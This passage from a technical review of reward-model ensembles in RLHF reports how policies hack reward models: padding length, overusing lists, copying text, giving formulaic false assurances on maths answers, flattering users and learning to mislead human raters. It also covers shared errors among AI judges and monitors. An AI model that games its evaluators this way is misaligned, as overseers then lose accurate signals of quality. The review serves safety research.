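Without a KL penalty, the gold score still fell during training under both cautious rules, though less than with a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the fall with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large (0.2), which removed much of the improvement. In ensemble runs extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the gold score stayed close to its best level.

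Increasing an ensemble from three reward models to four gave a noticeable gain, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles still helped when their members were about as large as the policy. The member with the worst loss on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n, while some members with better losses did, so this loss did not show whether a reward model was safe to optimise against.

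The printed examples show errors that the gold score can miss. One prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model names the right airport, then keeps repeating that it is a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules don't get stuck repeating themselves, but one puts the airport 43 miles away and the other puts it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. The ensemble removed the repetition but not the false details, which small reward models have little ability to detect.

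### Tests with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons and tested finetune and pretrain ensembles, each with five members. A larger reward model compared each optimised response with one from the starting policy. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to choose among 64 summaries, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time. The win rates for ensembles of models that size were as follows.

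| Rule | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Every pretrain ensemble beat every finetune ensemble, whichever rule combined the scores, so the source of the members' diversity mattered more than the rule. The plain mean was the best rule in both columns. On summaries, cautious rules did slightly better than the mean in some ensembles of smaller reward models, whose scores are probably noisier.

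The gains were smaller on assistant replies. When the best of 32 replies was chosen by a single reward model, the chosen reply won 77.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a finetune ensemble and 81.6% for a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean of their models' scores.

A developer could use the same computing power to score responses with one larger reward model instead of several smaller ones. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each won 85.0% of the summary comparisons, almost exactly the same as one model with 3 billion parameters. On assistant replies, the five smaller models did slightly better, winning 79.2% against 77.9%. The two options therefore performed about equally well in these tests, but pretraining five models from scratch is much harder to arrange than fine-tuning one.

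Reinforcement learning produced clear cases of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies when the policy was trained on the mean score of an ensemble of reward models with 220 million parameters each.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
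|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy hardly changes and all three columns look alike. As the penalty weakens, the single model's policy gets worse first and the pretrain ensemble's gets worse last. At the weakest penalty, all three score below their best, so the ensembles delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

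Penalising disagreement didn't reliably help here. At the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

Ensembles of larger reward models made the policies more robust. On both tasks, the score for a pretrain ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models was still rising at the weakest penalty tested. On the factual consistency task, both kinds of ensemble gave only small improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model there led the policy to the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries.

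These scores may overstate the quality of all the policies. The separate language model used as a second judge also rated the ensembles' results above those of single reward models. In reinforcement learning, however, its judgements showed more hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

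Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, and prevent it in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that ensembles beat single models almost everywhere, and that a policy could still hack an ensemble when the KL penalty was weak or absent.

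The labels are probably the most important difference. In the gold-model design, the clean labels come from the same model that later judges the policy, so they contain no mistakes by that standard. The added noise is random, so it has no pattern for a network to learn. All five members saw the same flipped labels but apparently fitted them differently, since they disagreed much more from the outset when the labels were noisy. An ensemble can remove this kind of error. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring answers that look thorough, and every member can learn those from the same data.

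Coste's team mainly checked whether the gold score fell, while Eisenstein's team also measured features of the responses, such as their length, and found habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. A policy can acquire such habits while its gold score is still rising, as the invented distances to Seattle's airport show.

Differences in training may also have contributed. Coste and colleagues recorded the score and the KL divergence during a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence, so it may not have found the ensemble's worst errors either. The gold score held up in the extended run of 10,000 steps, which partly answers this objection.

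Neither study shows what would happen with current systems, because the largest reward models had 1.3 billion parameters in one and 3 billion in the other. Larger reward models were generally harder to hack, but a larger policy might also be better at finding their remaining errors.

### Cheaper ensembles and the diversity they give up

An ordinary ensemble of five reward models requires five networks in memory and five passes to score each response. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this memory and computation, but each makes the members more alike.

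| Design | What the members share | What can differ | Passes per response, five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | Architecture, source of text and comparisons | All the weights, from the start of pretraining | 5 |
| Finetune ensemble | Also the pretrained network they start from | All the weights, but only through fine-tuning | 5 |
| Low-rank adapters | A frozen pretrained network | A small set of added weights, and the output layer | 5 |
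| Several heads | The whole network except its last layer | The output layer | 1 |
| Weight averaging | A single merged network | Nothing at the time of scoring | 1 |

**Low-rank adapters** keep the pretrained weights fixed and add a small correction to them for each member of the ensemble. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix contains about 4.2 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 represents the correction as the product of two thin matrices with about 33,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many, so each additional member takes very little storage. Members can still develop somewhat different internal features, but they all start from the same pretrained network.

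**Several heads** on one network share even more. A head is the output layer that turns the network's internal features into a score, so all the heads score a response from the same features. If the network represents two responses identically, each head gives both the same score, and disagreement between heads can't reveal how the responses differ.

The loss of diversity may matter little in some settings. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on one network with three separate reward models. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Both ensembles used the minimum of their three scores, and training ran long enough for the gold score to fall when the policy used a single reward model. The two ensembles reached similar gold scores, averaged over three seeds. The shared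 network needed one pass over the training data, while each separate model needed three.

This is encouraging, but the full ensemble was not a very demanding baseline. It was a finetune ensemble, whose members were similar to each other. It also had only three members, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from a fourth. The labels again came from a gold model. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement in such ensembles is only weakly related to error. They suggest the more varied questions in their dataset could explain why heads worked better for them, but they did not test this.

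**Weight averaging** combines several reward models into one before scoring, by averaging their corresponding weights. Ramé and colleagues introduced a version called WARM (weight averaged reward models) in 2024, in which the reward models are all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. If the models differ only in their output layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores, because each score is a weighted sum of the same features. If earlier layers also differ, it only approximates averaging the scores, and the approximation works when fine-tuning has left the models' weights close together.

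Separately pretrained networks usually can't be merged by averaging their weights. Suppose that the first unit in one network responds to length and the second to accuracy, while another network has them the other way round. The two networks may give identical scores, but after averaging, both units respond to a mixture of length and accuracy. Weight averaging therefore depends on the shared starting point that makes finetune ensembles less diverse. It also produces only one score per response, so there is no disagreement to penalise or monitor.

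Eisenstein and colleagues noted that the work on low-rank adapters and weight averaging had covered only finetune ensembles. These methods reduce the computing resources needed for this weaker kind of ensemble, but their results don't show what a developer would gain by pretraining the members separately.

### Moving less where the scores are uncertain

Disagreement can also control how far the policy moves. In the 2025 study that used ten reward models, Banerjee and colleagues changed the KL penalty so that it depends on the response. Their version of PPO maximises the average over the policy's responses of

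$$\bar r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the ten scores and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. Ordinary PPO in their comparison has the same objective with $\sigma^2$ replaced by 1. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3. The objective then subtracts 2.3 when the variance of the scores is 1, and 9.2 when it is 4. So the policy can move cheaply towards responses on which the members agree, and has to earn a much higher score to justify moving towards the others.

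The researchers used each method to train 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then scored the trained copies with a larger reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth.

| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the true score across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

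The difference between the averages was not statistically significant, but the variance-aware method was more reliable. About 4 of its 80 policies ended up below the starting policy, instead of about 23. That matters to a developer who can do only one training run.

Some of this benefit may come from the policies staying closer to their starting point. The ten models' scores on benchmark responses had an average variance above 4. If the variance was similar during training, the variance-aware policies had a KL penalty several times stronger than the ordinary ones. A fairer comparison would give ordinary PPO a stronger fixed penalty, so that both methods moved the policy equally far on average.

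The ten reward models also shared one network. Banerjee and colleagues trained a single reward model, froze its network, and trained ten heads on top of it. Together the heads had 20,480 adjustable weights, about one for every 100,000 in the network. Sharing the network reduced storage from roughly 90 gigabytes to 9. The heads disagreed about the gap between preferred and rejected responses as well as about individual scores, so they differed in more than their zero points.

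It is less clear what that disagreement measures. Fitting a head to a frozen network is ordinary logistic regression, which has no separate local optima, so heads trained for long enough would end up with the same weights, except where the comparisons leave those weights undetermined. These heads were trained on only half the dataset, so part of their disagreement may reflect unfinished training.

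The paper also proves that variance-aware optimisation is less likely to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that errors average to zero and are independent across responses. An error shared by all the heads breaks the first assumption. It also adds nothing to the variance, so the policy would move towards it with only the usual low penalty.

In further tests, language models returned a range of plausible scores for each text, and the researchers drew the training reward at random from that range. The risk of ending up worse than the starting policy fell in all six combinations of policy and scoring model, from 36% to 7% in one case but only from 48% to 41% in another. The advantage shrank when the researchers made the uncertainty more uniform across responses, as expected, because if every response has the same variance, the method is just ordinary PPO with a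 different KL penalty.

### Two tests from 2026

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble of prompted evaluators from different developers. These were general language models asked a question about a response, not reward models trained on human comparisons. The policy solved school mathematics problems, and each evaluator saw the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that it would answer "Yes".

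When the policy alone evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, apparently exploiting the evaluator's tendency to output "yes".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but the same collapse followed. The policy found templates that most evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

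This failure is more striking than it would be with an ordinary average, because averaging logarithms lets one low probability pull the result down much further. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. A policy therefore can't keep raising this reward for long by exploiting the errors of only one evaluator.

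The result comes from one task and small models, and one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed throughout training. The policy might have taken longer to exploit evaluators trained to judge mathematics. But the evaluators had different developers and pretraining, so they varied more in origin than the members of a T5 pretrain ensemble, and the policy still found an error that most of them shared.

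In the other test, which used trained reward models and best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab had five models from three families choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. They tried all 31 possible subsets of the five, so that a good result for larger ensembles couldn't be due to a lucky choice of members. The model that wrote the answers had 360 million parameters, and only about 3% of its answers were correct.

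For 44 of the questions, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The table shows how many correct answers each rule picked when it used all five reward models.

| Rule | Correct answers picked, out of a possible 44 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen on separate data | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to separate quality from shared biases | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
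| Weights chosen to minimise the variance of the error | 13 |

The three rules that beat the mean did so by one question, well within the margin of error. The benefit of using an ensemble was clearer. Five reward models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and they overrated their chosen answers by less.

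An earlier test by the same researchers suggests why the gains were modest. They measured the errors of four of these reward models, from three families, against the scores of a separate reference reward model. The errors overlapped so much that the four were worth only about 1.5 independent models, though this figure may be too low because any mistake by the reference model counts as an error shared by all four. When choosing among 32 answers, a single model overrated its choice by an average of 1.19 points with one answer generator and 1.27 with another, while the four models together overrated theirs by 0.80 and 0.69. The quality of the chosen answer improved less, with regret falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, so the main benefit of the extra models was a less inflated score.

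## When do all the reward models make the same mistake?

Reward models tend to make the same mistake when they share its cause. That cause may be an error in the human labels, the use of a single score for people who want different things, a bias in the base model, or how the networks generalize to text unlike anything in their training data.

### Five hacks that worked on whole ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against their T5 reward models and found five habits that set the new responses far apart from both the starting policy's responses and those in the human comparisons. They then tracked each habit during training, both in a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and in policies each trained on a single member. The reward models in this analysis had 770 million parameters.

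| Task | Habit | In the training data | After training on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Answering with a list | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies | About 50% of replies |
| Reddit summaries | Writing more | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Length doubles |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | Preferred summaries copy slightly more | Longest copied passage doubles |
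| News summaries | Writing less | No comparisons used | Length falls quickly |
| News summaries | Leaving out numbers | No comparisons used | Numbers become much rarer |

The news summaries got worse because the reward models for that task judged only whether the article supported the summary. If an article reports that four brothers aged 37, 42, 44 and 50 have denied fraud, the summary "Four brothers have appeared in court" omits the ages and so can't get them wrong. Every member rewarded this kind of caution, arguably correctly by the standard it had learned. That standard left out whether a summary is informative, so no choice of random seed could have made the models judge it.

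Eisenstein and colleagues describe all five habits as errors shared by every member of the ensemble, but the evidence for lists is a little weaker than for the others. Lists rose to about half of replies for three of the five members and for the ensemble. When an ensemble uses the mean, high scores for lists from three members can be enough to push the policy toward them. The researchers found these habits by inspection, so there may be others they didn't notice.

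### How a slight tendency grows

The summary hacks started from a real preference in the data for slightly longer summaries. Suppose three reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 points for every extra ten words. If the two summaries in a typical training pair differ by ten words, the longer one gets about 0.1 extra points, which raises a 50% predicted chance of being preferred to 52.5%. An error that small hardly affects accuracy on held-out comparisons.

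Now suppose the policy learns to write 200 extra words. The three models add 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 points, and the average gain of 2.0 raises a 50% prediction to 88%. The models disagree more than before, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points, but the reward grows just as fast. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a gain of 1.67, and taking the minimum leaves 1.6. Either rule would only slow the policy's move toward longer answers, because all three models reward extra length.

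Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. They cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two answers are nearly tied, but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training moves responses away from the boundary and into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

This explanation fits length and copying better than it fits lists. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so a simple count doesn't show that people favoured them. The reward models may have linked lists to something else that people liked, such as thoroughness, or the models' preference for lists may have come from pretraining. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

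### Mistakes that start with the labels

When people make a systematic mistake, a reward model has to reproduce it to fit their answers well. Suppose 60% of labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. The Bradley-Terry model fits this best when the wrong answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. With few comparisons, some reward models might score the correct answer higher by chance. With more comparisons, the gap in every model moves towards 0.41, so the models agree more closely and prefer the wrong answer more reliably.

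Labellers favour several surface features. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a way to simulate human feedback with language models, reports that people preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time and outputs with lists 69% of the time. These numbers alone don't prove that people were mistaken.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that one surface feature was exaggerated and the rest stayed as constant as possible. The features were length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork comparisons.

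Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. So when the features came with no gain in content, people slightly disliked them on average, but the reward model tended to choose responses that had them.

The training data are a likely cause. When only one response in a Skywork pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This weak preference may be sensible, since jargon in ordinary responses may come with real expertise, but it could still teach every model to reward jargon for its own sake. On rewritten pairs, the four reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on average, about both jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the models, which don't show how often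 all four were wrong together. But for an average to exceed half, at least three models must be wrong on some of the same pairs.

A strong preference that all the models share, such as their preference for structured responses, is not necessarily an error. People had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of the relevant training pairs, and the models chose it in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. The people who judged the rewritten pairs liked structure about as much as the models did, so the higher rate is not clear evidence that training exaggerated the preference. The models' disagreement with these people was only about 15%, the lowest for any feature.

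The researchers reduced some of the shared errors by adding pairs in which the rejected response had the exaggerated feature, then fine-tuning the reward models again. Conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, which the models had not been favouring more than people did. Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the errors or their reduction.

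### Flattery, confidence and answers people can't check

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known error that researchers have traced to labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses 23 features, such as whether a response matches the user's beliefs, to predict which of two responses people chose in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. With the other features held equal, people tended to choose the response that matched the user's beliefs. Training any reward model to fit this dataset well therefore encourages the same tendency.

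*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the tendency varies between datasets. It examined three sets of human comparisons to test whether the preferred responses were more validating, especially when the user's claim was wrong or unsupported. It found no general preference for agreement, and the signal that could teach sycophancy appeared only with particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to annotators. This weakens the idea that people simply like flattery, but a developer who trains all the members of an ensemble on one dataset still has reason to worry, because they all learn from the same mixture.

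*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive responses were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Assertiveness distorted their judgements of which errors a response contained, so asking the same annotators to mark errors separately would not fully remove the problem.

The most troubling case is when people cannot tell whether an answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measures how often people misjudged answers before and after a policy was trained on human feedback. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one question-answering task, which is worse than guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. People approved of the answers more after training, although they were not necessarily more correct.

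The policy here has already learned to convince the people who would label new comparisons, so every reward model trained on their labels would learn to reward whatever convinces them. Collecting new comparisons, normally a sensible response to reward hacking, would therefore not correct the mistake.

### One score for people who want different things

Labels can also mislead reward models even when no labeller makes a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions.

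Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and must either mention or leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and 20% from low-income families. In invented numbers, leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to a high-income student, mentioning it is worth 10 points to a low-income student, and the other option is worth 0 to each. Mentioning it is then worth 2.0 points on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But the comparisons record only which option each student prefers, not how much it matters to them. Because 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, a reward model scores that option log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher.

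Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two options, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count if every pair is compared equally often and the data are unlimited. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The Borda count is also used as a voting rule, and a compromise that is nobody's first choice can win under it. In the next example, half the users want a brief answer and half want a detailed one.

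| Response | Value to users who want brevity | Value to users who want detail | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Detailed | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Medium, badly written | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | −0.53 |

The medium answer wins because both groups prefer it to the badly written one, and each group prefers it to the answer meant for the other group. With enough data, every member of an ensemble gives it the highest score, so the members agree closely on an answer that neither group likes much. An assistant that asked users how much detail they wanted could give each user an answer worth 10.

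The fitted scores also cannot distinguish an even split from general indifference. The brief and detailed answers both score 0, which would be right if everyone were indifferent between them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish unanimous annotators from evenly split ones. That is too strong for a single pair, because unanimous annotators would produce a large gap in scores and evenly split ones would produce none.

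Hidden context doesn't always cause errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if it affects every response like independent random noise with the same distribution, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. The ranking can go wrong when some responses matter much more to some people than to others. In general, no method can recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. So neither a larger ensemble nor a better loss function would help the low-income students.

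The researchers also studied a real dataset with hidden context. In this dataset, from Anthropic, some labellers were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model isn't told which instruction a labeller followed. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

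| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. This fits the theory, because a harmful answer can win many comparisons on helpfulness. Retraining with a new random seed would still leave the model without information about which instruction applied to which label.

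As a remedy, the researchers had one reward model predict a range of values for each response, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They then computed

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

the share of the variation in value that the text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together, so the measure picked up the mixed instructions without being told about them. In another version of the model, scoring each response by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak failures from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

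The predicted range captures aleatoric uncertainty, which here comes from variation among the people or instructions behind the labels, while disagreement between ensemble members captures epistemic uncertainty. A low $r^2$ does not necessarily mean that the people or instructions varied, because careless labelling also lowers it.

### Errors from a common starting point

Some errors that reward models share come from the base model rather than the labels. For example, reward models built on Llama inherit different values from those built on Gemma. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to prefer responses from their own model family, and that training on preference data made for Tulu increased the preference for Tulu's responses. The base model and the data can therefore both bias a reward model towards the same responses.

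*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that reward models' scores can follow a pattern even when the labels contain no information. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons with a growing share of the labels swapped at random. They used two very different networks, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and several seeds for each. Swapping half the labels makes them random, yet the correlation between score and length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with clean labels.

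A correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained by length. But coin-flip labels cannot train a model to score long answers higher, so that tendency presumably came from the pretrained network or the training procedure, and members of an ensemble usually share both. The result also suggests that noisy labels can increase shared error as well as member-specific error.

### How alike are the errors of language-model judges?

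Nobody has measured shared errors among trained reward models on as large a scale as among general language models. Developers often prompt general language models to act as judges, and the similarity of their errors gives a rough idea of what to expect from reward models built on the same model families.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as they would be for people too.

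Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, as expected. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

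Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, independent errors would make them agree on 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 85%, $\kappa$ is 0.57. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options.

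Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Nine judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

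Even a large group of models can all get the same question wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models answered 160 of more than 12,000 questions incorrectly, though they all chose the same wrong answer on only one of them. A few of these failures may be errors in the answer key, but a developer who relied on agreement between models could not tell which.

### The effective number of judges

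The formula for the effective number of independent members, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, also applies to a panel of $J$ judges. Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between records of which items each judge got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine models was worth. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had 100 human answers, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and at that correlation a panel of any size is worth at most 2.6.

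All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. They answered unanimously on 319 items and were correct on 290 of them, so all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29. On the other 22 of the 51, they split between the two wrong answers, so disagreement would at least have flagged those items. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

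The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for independent judges with the same individual accuracies. A more recent test, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), had a similar result. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

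Choosing judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues explain why even a clear fall in correlation may not matter much. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim at the rate

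$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second judge with one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce shared errors to 8.2%. But if the new judge is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, shared errors go back up to 9.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly.

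One weakness of the effective number is that it uses only pairs of judges, so it doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. If three judges are each wrong half the time and no two judges' errors are correlated, the effective number is three, but all three can be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 25% of items.

Measuring shared error also requires correct answers to compare with. Afrin and Shihab proved that independent noise in the reference answers looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If four judges have independent errors with variance 1 and the reference has an error variance of 0.5, the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.33, and the four seem to be worth only two independent judges. Some of Kohli's items are ambiguous, so the majority answer may not be the only defensible one. Ambiguity probably isn't the main reason the judges' errors look shared,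 because on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

### From prompted judges to trained reward models

The closest link between the two is a test in which Kohli's nine judges chose between pairs of responses from RewardBench. The judges' effective number was 1.99, so their similarity isn't limited to questions about logic. That is a little above the rough figure of 1.5 for Afrin and Shihab's four trained reward models.

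Trained reward models may share more errors than prompted judges do. Members of an ensemble usually train on the same comparisons, so they share the labellers' mistakes as well as any from pretraining. Members of a finetune ensemble also share a base model, while Kohli's judges came from seven families. But the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues built against one public reward model transferred poorly to others, so reward models also have large errors that they don't share.

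Prompted judges and reward models can make different errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three prompted judges alongside the four reward models, and the judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it at roughly the human rate, but that doesn't mean they had learned what people wanted, because their choices conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. If people choose the flattering response half the time, a judge whose choices are unrelated to theirs would conflict with them on 50%.

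We also don't know whether reward models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that this happens in general language models, but in the T5 experiment, larger reward models mostly agreed less about which response was best. The T5 models stopped at 3 billion parameters, however, and reward models can choose different responses from a set of good ones without making different mistakes. Most of the measurements on judges also come from fixed questions. Training pushes a policy toward responses that score well with the whole ensemble, so shared errors will appear far more often than in a fixed test.

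## What else can detect a wrong objective when the true one is unknown?

An ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share, so detecting it requires extra information. This can be as little as the assumption that every question has a right answer, or as much as separate measurements of quality.

### Logical alarms

Suppose two judges each mark ten responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Judge 1 accepts nine and judge 2 accepts two. We want each judge to be right about more than half of the acceptable responses and more than half of the unacceptable ones. Judge 1 rejected only one response, so it can meet this standard only if at most one response is unacceptable. Judge 2 accepted only two, so it can meet the standard only if at most three are acceptable. Both conditions can hold only if there are at most four responses, but there are ten, so at least one judge must fall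 short whatever the right answers are.

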